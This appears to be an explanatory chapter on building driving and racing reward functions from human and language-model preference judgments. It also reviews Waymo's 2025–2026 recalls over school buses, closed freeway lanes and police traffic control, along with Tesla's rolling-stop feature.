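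## Rewards built from the judgments of people and language models

People can often tell which of two drives is more considerate, even if they can't write a rule for it. Researchers have used these judgments to test rules written by experts, and to choose or train a reward when nobody had written a rule. The results depend on who judges, what they can see and how much they agree.

### What a crowd finds reasonable

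Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collected judgments of this kind for the self-driving company Motional. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic situations, then showed 65 annotators pairs of videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways and asked them to pick the more reasonable drive. The annotators came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had reported driving at least 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

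People often disagreed. In 39 per cent of pairs, at least a fifth of the annotators chose the less popular drive. To get one answer per pair, Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each drive a score s and assumes that

P(drive 1 preferred to drive 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Fitting the model finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, and the drive with the higher score counts as the right answer. The median annotator agreed with these answers 84.1 per cent of the time.

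The researchers then tested whether 14 driving rules could predict the answers. Several of the rules concern manners. A car breaks one if it forces a vehicle with the right of way to change course, and another if it doesn't slow down enough to show a pedestrian in its path that it will leave room. Each drive received a score for how badly it broke each rule, and different models combined the scores. One model was a ranked rulebook like those of Censi and colleagues, and the experts who wrote it had not seen the answers. Another, logistic regression, fitted a weight to each rule and added up the weighted scores, much like an ordinary reward function. A third, the random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees and can capture more complicated patterns.

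The random forest matched the crowd's answer on 82.3 per cent of pairs and logistic regression on 79.1 per cent. The rulebook matched it on 78.4 per cent, with a small decision tree used for pairs where the rulebook ranked neither option higher. The rulebook's ranking, written without any votes, therefore did about as well as weights fitted to votes. All the models did much better on pairs where people agreed.

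| Share of annotators choosing the more popular drive | Pairs | Random forest correct | Rulebook correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 61% | 57% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65% | 66% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 76% | 72% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 83% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 93% | 87% |

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages, because a method can agree closely with people on average and still choose badly in rare, serious cases. In one pair, all 14 annotators preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed very close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook chose the close pass because it ranked staying on the correct side higher and ignored how small the breach was. The fitted models made a worse mistake. In a choice between hitting a vehicle and hitting a pedestrian, 29 of 34 people preferred the car that hit the vehicle, but logistic regression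 and the random forest both chose the one that hit the pedestrian.

The votes also helped correct the rules. The rule on leaving room for pedestrians in the road scored one drive worse than a much faster one, but 33 of 34 people preferred the slower drive, which suggests that the rule should count speed more heavily. Other votes showed that the list lacked a rule about giving way at a pedestrian crossing.

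The study has clear limits. The other road users followed fixed paths, so they could not react to the car. The videos didn't always show whether there had been a collision, and speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation. The annotators were also onlookers, and a driver who has to brake for someone pushing in might judge the same merge more harshly.

### A racing reward written from one sentence

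Ma and colleagues tried to get a whole reward function from a short request. They asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and deliberately left the wording vague. Sophy's designers had written their reward by hand, after finding too few labelled collisions to train a model of fault. Here a language model wrote the reward, and other judges chose between the results. Each round had five steps:

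1. The language model GPT-4o described possible reward terms in plain English, then wrote them as code and gave each a weight. It produced ten reward functions.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier comparisons of agents.
3. Reinforcement learning trained one agent on each of the five.
4. GPT-4.1, used as a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), compared every pair of agents, and a ranking step picked the best.
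5. A person, one of the researchers, watched the best agent and commented on it in words. GPT-4o used the comments to revise that agent's reward in the next round.

After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent on the last reward for five times as long. GPT-4o had no access to the game's code, so it had to rely on a list of the available variables, such as the cars' positions, and its existing knowledge of racing.

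This is still trial and error, which Booth and colleagues found nearly all practitioners using, but the language model carries out most of it.

### Ranking the agents

For each pair of agents, the vision-language model received up to three minutes of video, split into 15-second clips, along with numerical data on the cars. It described and compared the two agents clip by clip. A language model then read all the descriptions and chose one agent; it could not declare a tie. If a description left out a shove, the language model could not consider it when choosing.

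Five agents make ten pairs, and Ma and colleagues turned the ten choices into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry model that Helou and colleagues used. Because each agent meets every other exactly once, counting wins gives the same order.

To check the model's choices, ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs of agents from video. People agreed with each other on 78.5 per cent of pairs, and the model agreed with them on 74.1 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model closed about 85 per cent of the gap between guessing and human agreement. It needed the numerical data to do this, since its agreement with people was 71.5 per cent with the numbers alone but 63.0 per cent with video alone, which is all the people had. A similar judge would probably do worse on real racing footage without exact data on every car.

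### The filter

Training an agent is expensive, so the filter tries to reject poor reward functions beforehand. It uses the metric from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. For each earlier comparison, it calculates the average reward that a new function would have given each of the two recorded drives, and checks whether the preferred drive scores higher. If the function agrees with k of n comparisons, its score is

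σ = (2k − n) / n

A function scores 1 if it agrees with every comparison, −1 if it disagrees with every comparison, and 0.6 if it agrees with eight out of ten.

Ma and colleagues found that the filter needed about 100 comparisons to predict which agents the judge would prefer comfortably better than chance. Their main experiment added ten per round, so the filter had none in the first round and at most 30 in the fourth. They concluded that it had probably contributed little. A rough calculation shows why so few comparisons were little help. If the comparisons were independent, a reward function that ranked drives at random would agree with at least seven out of ten about 17 per cent of the time, so one or two of the ten candidates in each round would look good by luck. The chance of it agreeing with at least 70 out of 100 is tiny.

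The filter has another weakness that more comparisons would not remove. It tests a reward function on drives that earlier agents produced, but a new agent tries other ways of driving during training. If the function has a loophole that no earlier agent used, it can match every past comparison and still produce an unsporting driver.

### What the agents achieved

The researchers repeated the whole process ten times. They also ran two reduced versions. The first generated only one reward per round, so it needed no filter or ranking. The second replaced the human comments with a language model's description of the agent. The table gives the results for the final agents.

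| Version | Passed the conduct limits | Finished higher than Sophy on average | Best agent's average distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system without human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

Sophy averaged 318 metres behind the leader, and a human player in the top 5 per cent averaged 549.

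Human comments seem to have mattered most for conduct. Eight of the ten agents passed in the version with comments but no machine ranking, and only three passed in the version with the ranking but no comments. The difference between eight and ten could easily be chance. Most of the agents that failed without human comments probably spent too long touching other cars or off the track, which is what the limits measured.

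The language model's reward functions also covered a fairly narrow part of sportsmanship. Ma and colleagues sorted the terms in 200 generated reward functions into the ten most common categories. Every function had terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and making progress. A reward for clean overtaking appeared in 59 per cent, and a penalty for overtaking off the track in 3.5 per cent. Unlike Sophy's passing bonus, the overtaking reward applies only to clean passes. None of the ten categories covers blocking, leaving room for a rival or working out who caused a collision.

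Much of the remaining difference between good and bad reward functions was in the weights. The researchers found that they could adjust the weights of nearly any generated function until it correlated almost perfectly with the best one. They then retrained agents on two poor reward functions adjusted this way, and one of the new agents finished higher but collided more than expected. Collisions take up little of a race, so two reward functions can agree almost everywhere and still differ on the few moments a steward would care about.

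### The conduct test

The ten-out-of-ten result depends on a lenient test. Ma and colleagues measured conduct by the total time an agent spent touching other cars and the total time it spent off the course. They trained five Sophy agents and set the limit for each measure at the highest value among the five. An agent therefore passed if it did no worse than the worst Sophy agent on each measure. The researchers acknowledge that this favours Sophy, which passes by definition.

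Contact time does not measure fault, as was also the case for Lee and colleagues' camera-based agent. It does not measure force either, so a hard shove lasting a tenth of a second counts for less than two cars gently rubbing doors along a straight.

The agents raced from last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, in one car on one track, and no steward reviewed the races. The evaluation covered a hundred races, but the researchers kept only the middle half by performance. An otherwise clean agent that caused a pile-up in one race in ten could still pass if those races were among its best or worst. Stewards judge incidents individually and can penalize a driver for a single bad one.

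The experiment shows that a one-sentence request and some comments can replace much of the work of writing a racing reward. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were sporting, and having expert judges watch them race would have been a natural final test.

### Evolving a road-driving reward

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used human comparisons more heavily. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each of seven generations, and reinforcement learning trained a simulated car with each function. GPT-4 produced each new generation by changing one term of a successful function or combining terms from two of them. Eureka, an earlier system used for comparison, keeps only the best function from each round.

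In each generation, ten people compared 20 pairs of videos each, for a total of 1,400 judgments. They chose the better drive and ticked boxes for what was good or needed work, and GPT-4 received these remarks as text. The votes became ratings under the Elo system used in chess, in which every driver starts at 1,500 and the expected chance of A beating B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two ratings. A new group of people then compared the best cars from each method with a human driver. The last column applies the formula to the published ratings.

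| Driver | Rating | Expected share preferring REvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1586 | 48% |
| REvolve | 1575 | – |
| REvolve with automatic feedback | 1529 | 57% |
| Eureka | 1499 | 61% |
| Eureka with automatic feedback | 1411 | 72% |
| Reward designed by experts | 1397 | 74% |

REvolve's car was rated almost as high as the human driver, but the ratings are imprecise. A single win between two equally rated drivers puts them 32 points apart, so the 11-point gap between the human and REvolve means very little. REvolve's lead over the expert-designed reward is more convincing.

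The results were much worse in busier traffic. Hazra and colleagues retrained cars with the same reward functions in a setting where several other cars were manoeuvring. On average, REvolve's car lasted 135 of 1,000 steps before it crashed or broke the speed limits, and the car trained with the expert-designed reward lasted 71. The human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suggest that the car's vision sometimes missed oncoming vehicles. If so, the reward function may not be at fault, but the test is no evidence that the car had learned to interact well with other drivers.

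Human judgment also entered before the voting, through the instructions given to GPT-4. The car was to avoid crashing, drive smoothly at 9 to 10.5 metres per second and stay near the centre of the road. Knox and colleagues warn against hints like the last one, and none of the instructions covered consideration for others. Voters could reward considerate driving only if some of the cars happened to show it.

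### Planners tuned on preferences

More recent work has applied preferences directly to planners. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 recordings that Waymo's cars made of unusual situations, including cut-ins and encounters with cyclists. For some recordings, expert raters gave each of three possible five-second paths a score from 0 to 10. A planner's score depends on which rated path its own path most resembles.

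Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, tested whether a vision-language model could supply the preferences. For each scene, their planner proposed 12 paths and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the best, which gave 11 pairs of a chosen path and a rejected one. They then adjusted the planner by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces

L = −ln S(β ln(p₁/q₁) − β ln(p₂/q₂)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

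Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the planner now gives the chosen and rejected paths, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities before tuning, and β controls how far the planner may move from its starting point. Before tuning, L is 0.69. With β = 1, if the chosen path becomes twice as likely and the rejected path half as likely, L falls to 0.22.

| Training | Rater score | Average distance from the top-rated path |
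|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 | 3.20 m |
| Machine-chosen pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation plus human-rated pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation plus machine-chosen pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Almost two-thirds of the improvement in rater score came from imitating the path that people rated highest. Gemini's pairs then raised the score more than the human pairs did, but this doesn't show that Gemini was the better judge. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues point out that each scene had at most three human pairs and up to 11 from Gemini. When they scored Gemini's chosen paths directly, those paths scored only about 1 per cent higher than the ones to which the planner already assigned the highest probability. Human pairs also brought the planner closer to the path people liked best.

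Their scores cannot be compared with those on the benchmark's public leaderboard, because the planner had extra training data and information. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists published planners that score about 7.85 on the benchmark's hidden test.

The raters gave each path a single score, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from better manners. In the example that Xu, Jerfel and colleagues illustrate, a pedestrian has almost finished crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The original planner hangs back, while the tuned one makes more progress, as the raters preferred. Their preference may well be reasonable, but it doesn't include the pedestrian's view.

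Some systems described as preference-based involve no human judges. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds its preferences from rule-based scores and closeness to an expert's path. This may improve a planner, but the preferences will not reflect any norm that is absent from both the rules and the expert's driving.

Other researchers tune planners to the tastes of the person in the car. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat human driving as a mixture of styles and reward a planner for staying close to examples of one style, such as aggressive driving. *Drive As You Like* (2025) gives one planner separate outputs for different driving strategies. Both avoid averaging people's styles into one that suits no one. But a passenger's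 taste is a poor guide to a norm that protects people outside the car, because someone who enjoys aggressive driving gets all of the benefit and shares the risk with everyone nearby.

### Training a machine to judge

A common score for planned paths, used with the NAVSIM benchmark, penalises a car for staying more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. It can therefore penalise a driver who moves over to give somebody room. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 5,730 cases in which this score looked doubtful, each pairing a human driver's path with an alternative. They then trained a vision-language model to judge the pairs.

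On 1,166 test pairs, the trained judge agreed with the human label 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for GPT-5 without special training and 41.4 per cent for the standard score. However, Song and colleagues had picked cases likely to expose the standard score's faults. The trained judge also changed its verdict on 18 per cent of pairs when they swapped the order of the two paths.

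The labels came from one person, the study's main author, who discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. That person preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing the human path would have scored 78.2 per cent, slightly more than the trained judge. The judge's input did not identify the human path, but the judge may have learned to recognise human driving as much as to assess the situation. Most of its training labels were based on the assumption that the human path was better.

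On pairs that differed only in how much progress the car made, GPT-5 did much better when the researchers gave it written instructions based on the annotator's guidelines, agreeing with the labels 82 per cent of the time. But this required putting much of the norm into words, which learning from judgments was supposed to avoid.

### When judges disagree

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although Ma and colleagues treat the 78.5 per cent agreement between people as an upper bound for their model. Suppose that in every pair of drives, 80 per cent of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random then agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 80 per cent of the time. This is why the median annotator in the Reasonable Crowd study could agree with the crowd's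 answer 84.1 per cent of the time even though people disagreed about many of the pairs.

Whether the majority answer is the right one to learn depends on why people disagree. Combining many votes removes errors if people share a norm and some of them missed a detail in the video, but it removes the minority's view if they hold different norms. The agreement rate alone does not show which is the case. It would help to check whether the same people dissent in similar situations, or to ask them for their reasons, as Helou and colleagues recommend for future studies.

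The difference matters because a model trained only on the majority's answer may follow it every time, even when the majority is narrow. If 60 per cent of people prefer a car to merge ahead and 40 per cent prefer it to wait, the model may always merge ahead. Song and colleagues discarded close cases, which makes a judge look more reliable but doesn't help it handle them. *DriveJudge* (2026) removed more unclear cases from the same data before testing its judge, leaving 862 pairs.

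A designer could also use the size of the majority. In the Reasonable Crowd study, the random forest's confidence correlated with human agreement (0.73), although it was trained only on the majority answers. The reward could include a large penalty for conduct that nearly everyone rejects and little or none where people are divided. Formula 1 stewards similarly give no penalty unless one driver was clearly to blame.

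A penalty requires a judgment of whether a single drive was acceptable, as stewards make, and comparisons alone can't provide it. People may split evenly between two drives because both are fine or because both are terrible, and the comparison gives the same result either way. Waymo's ratings from 0 to 10 come closer to such a judgment, but Song and colleagues point out that without a published scoring guide, it is unclear what separates a 7 from an 8.

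## What robotaxis and driver-assistance systems show on public roads

Companies seldom publish their reward functions, so an incident on a public road can show that a car behaved badly but rarely why. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, has published a little of its research. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a planner on recorded human driving and on a reward that covered only collisions and leaving the road. In the hardest test situations, it had 38 per cent fewer safety failures than a planner trained by imitation alone. Any courteous driving must have been learned mostly from the recordings. The study does not establish that Waymo's taxis use this planner.

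Recall reports are more useful for understanding cars in service. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's reports don't include reward weights, but some show which aim the software prioritized over another.

### Stopping for a school bus

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) is extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could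 classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move it to clear the path.

The feature had caused no such trouble until Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025. That release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, which led them to infer wrongly that they were blocking someone. In effect, the feature produced a courtesy based on a wrong estimate of what another driver needed. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term could fail in the same way, because it also depends on a prediction of how the other driver will react. A change elsewhere in the system could therefore worsen a car's conduct even if the designer left every reward weight alone.

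With the fix, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. This resembles reordering the rules in a rulebook. If staying stopped ranks first, a mistaken prediction about who is being held up can no longer make the car leave.

Waymo dated the first known case to 22 September. On 30 October it decided to update the cars outside its normal schedule, and it installed the update between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. In December its safety board decided on a recall after considering factors including how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

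The update does not seem to have fully solved the problem. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, referred to 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that one car had passed a stopped bus just after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

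A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The new ranking addresses only one reason a car might keep driving. It would not help a car that failed to recognise the bus or noticed the lights too late, although there is no public evidence yet that either explains the later violations.

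NHTSA's definition of bad conduct covers more than passing a bus while its arm is out. In its investigation, the agency also asked about cars that passed a bus preparing to load or unload, such as one just starting to extend its arm, and cars that passed as loading was ending. A penalty that begins only once the arm is fully extended would miss a car that speeds up to get past in time, whereas a considerate driver would see that children are about to cross and would slow down.

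### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with road works began some months before California's ban. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, the software in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

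A simple calculation shows how the two causes interact. Suppose a car can avoid a hazard in its own lane by moving into the next one. Let p be the car's estimate of the probability that the next lane is closed, C the penalty for entering a closed lane, and H the penalty for staying near the hazard. Moving over is better when

p × C < H

With invented values of 5 for H and 100 for C, the car moves over whenever it estimates the chance of a closure at below 5 per cent. Raising the penalty C to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.5 per cent, but a car that misses the cones and estimates the chance at 0.1 per cent will still move over. The car therefore needs both reliable recognition and a large enough penalty.

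Waymo's update, which reached every driverless car by 29 June, improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone, a sensible response to uncertainty. Freeway service resumed in late July after a pause that began in May, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

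The incidents resumed in October. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) give the dates and counts from the next recall report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
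| 9 November | Three cars enter freeway lanes that cones mark as closed |
| About 10 November | A car tries to pass a police roadblock on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause on freeways in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

News reports give different dates for the roadblock. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* dates it to 6 November, while Maxwell's *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026) dates it to 10 November. The later date fits better with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which places it in the week before 17 November, and with Rivers's account that it happened a day after the three cars entered the construction zone.

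### The police roadblock and the ban

The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, also called a rolling roadblock. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes how one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with an accident. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California but, on encountering one, slowed down and stayed behind the police without being told to.

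On Interstate 280, officers were holding back traffic while debris was cleared. According to Potter, the Waymo car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. The car then moved back into line. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. A passenger's video of the encounter drew more than 3.3 million views.

The main reason for the ban was that Waymo's cars kept entering active construction zones. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, found that Waymo's freeway driving therefore posed "an imminent hazard to public safety." The DMV noted that cars had continued to enter the zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents in May. The traffic break made famous by the video also contributed to the ban, a spokesperson told KQED.

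Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle before they can return to the state's freeways. The DMV gave no timetable. Waymo can still carry passengers on other roads, and Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

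The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those events. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The second recall concerns intersections where an officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished the update for it on 6 November.

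### When an instruction overrides the written rule

Lane markings, speed limits and traffic lights govern driving in ordinary conditions, but a police officer or a line of cones can suspend any of them. Drivers must usually obey an officer who waves them through a red light or holds them at a green one. This duty is a written rule, but what it requires depends on the officer's signal at the scene, such as a raised hand or a patrol car steered across the lanes.

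A designer can easily rank an officer's instruction above a traffic light, but recognising the instruction is harder. In a traffic break, no single movement is enough to identify it, because a patrol car may change lanes for other reasons. Drivers infer what the officer wants from the combination of flashing lights, low speed, weaving and empty road ahead. A planner that treats the patrol car as a slow vehicle with a gap beside it has an incentive to pass, because passing gains distance and need not cause a collision.

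A police officer's instruction can also still apply after a car loses sight of the officer. The recall over hand-directed intersections followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The car may have treated the order as over once it could no longer see the officer, whereas most human drivers would wait. An agent cannot learn to wait in this situation unless its state includes a record of the instruction, however large the penalty.

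Hogan also raises cases in which the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer, or an officer directs a robotaxi onto a freeway where it isn't permitted to drive. The car then has to judge authority as well as recognize a gesture. Drivers follow a passer-by who helps untangle a blocked junction, but would probably be more cautious if the same person waved them towards oncoming traffic.

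California has partly avoided the problem by making some instructions machine-readable. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can send a manufacturer an electronic request for its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. This should work well at a large fire or crash scene, but it is less suited to a traffic break, which officers may start with little notice and which moves down the road.

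### Driving like a person and breaking the law

In the school-bus and construction cases, cars did less than the law or an official required, though nobody intended them to. Tesla, by contrast, deliberately designed its software to break a traffic law. Many drivers slow to a crawl at a stop sign and roll through if they see nobody coming. From October 2020, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, could do the same.

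Tesla's rolling-stop feature let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if it detected no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, had enough visibility, and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla had in effect specified when it thought failing to stop would harm nobody. After meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. According to the recall report, the reason was that entering such a junction without stopping could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been no safety issue.

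Both positions have merit. On an empty residential street, a full stop delays the passengers and helps nobody directly. But the conditions depend on the car detecting everyone who matters, and stopping gives it more time to detect someone it has missed. A full stop also reassures other people at the junction, who cannot check whether the car has seen them.

Tesla has also let drivers choose how assertively the system drives. In 2021, the on-screen description of its "Assertive" profile said the car would follow more closely, change lanes more often and might perform rolling stops. In October 2025, the company introduced a faster profile called "Mad Max". NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla about that profile and that the human driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws. The same month, the agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full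 Self-Driving had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. These reports do not show that the profiles caused the violations.

Profiles are open to the same objection as planners tuned to a passenger's taste, because the people in front and behind have to put up with the shorter gaps. Profiles are less objectionable when they control things that mostly affect the people inside the car, such as how firmly the car accelerates on an empty road.

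Waymo has made its driverless cars more assertive. In 2025, David Margines, a product director at the company, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because cars that were too passive disrupted the traffic around them. A car that never takes its turn, for example, holds up the drivers behind it. But a more assertive car will sometimes take a gap that another driver expected it to leave. Sophy's developers faced a similar choice between timid and aggressive racing. Waymo has not published how it decides which gaps are acceptable.

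Traffic enforcement has lagged behind driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after what they said was an illegal U-turn, but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. California's 2026 rules let police cite driverless cars. Knox and colleagues considered using fines to measure obedience to the law, and under these rules a driverless car's violation can at least enter the record.

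### Crash rates and conduct

Waymo has good evidence that its cars crash less than people do. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites the company's latest figures, which show 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance.

Waymo calculates how often its cars crash per mile driven without a person at the wheel, then compares that rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. The human rate comes largely from police records, so the company adjusts it for unreported injury crashes. It also adjusts for the kinds of road and the parts of each city where its cars drive. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which makes the result harder to manipulate by judging blame generously, but also means that it depends partly on how other people drive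 around Waymo's cars.

However, a crash rate is a poor measure of manners. The 12 cited school-bus violations and the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November involved no collisions, so they did not raise the crash rate.

These breaches are also rare compared with the amount of driving. Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, or nearly three million between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven closed-lane incidents in that time is roughly one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, since many trips use only surface streets, but Waymo has not published how many trips use freeways.

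Rare breaches are hard to handle in a reward function. Suppose a habit gains one point on an average trip but leads a car into a construction zone once in 260,000 trips. The habit raises the average score unless the penalty for entering the zone is at least 260,000 points. A designer would also have to stage road closures in training, just as Sophy's developers staged slingshot passes.

A car that stops whenever it is unsure may seldom crash but still be a nuisance. Paoletto mentions that Waymo cars halted at intersections in San Francisco when a power cut put the traffic lights out. Drivers had to improvise an order for taking turns, and the stopped cars missed their turns and got in the way of others.

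Comparing a robotaxi with a good human driver also does not settle what counts as acceptable conduct. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. It also cited a model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

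If those figures are right, the car reacted better than an attentive person would have. But the comparison begins when the danger becomes visible, with both drivers already travelling at the car's speed. Many people would expect a careful driver to go slower beside parked cars while children are arriving at school. A model of human reactions can provide a standard for braking but not for approach speed, which needs a standard from another source.

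### What other road users make of these cars

There is less evidence on how other people judge deployed cars than on crashes. In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) analysed videos that members of the public had posted of Waymo cars and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving. They focused on yielding, where two road users settle who goes first, often through small changes in speed and position. The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them.

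Failing to go when another driver gives way can be impolite in a way that few reward functions would penalise. If a driver slows to let a car out and the car stays where it is, the driver loses time and may set off again just as the car finally moves.

Researchers can use videos of this kind to study the timing of an encounter closely, but people tend to post the odd or alarming ones, so the videos cannot show how common such failures are. The videos also seldom record what the other driver thought. The recordings of cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues studied have the same limitation.

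Waymo appears to respond to public complaints. Potter quotes the company as saying it took "public feedback seriously" while working on its freeway fixes, although it called the episodes largely isolated. Complaints over-represent incidents that look dramatic on a phone video, because a driver who has to brake slightly for a robotaxi every morning is unlikely to film it. A short survey of people who have just driven near a robotaxi would better show whether they mind how it drives.
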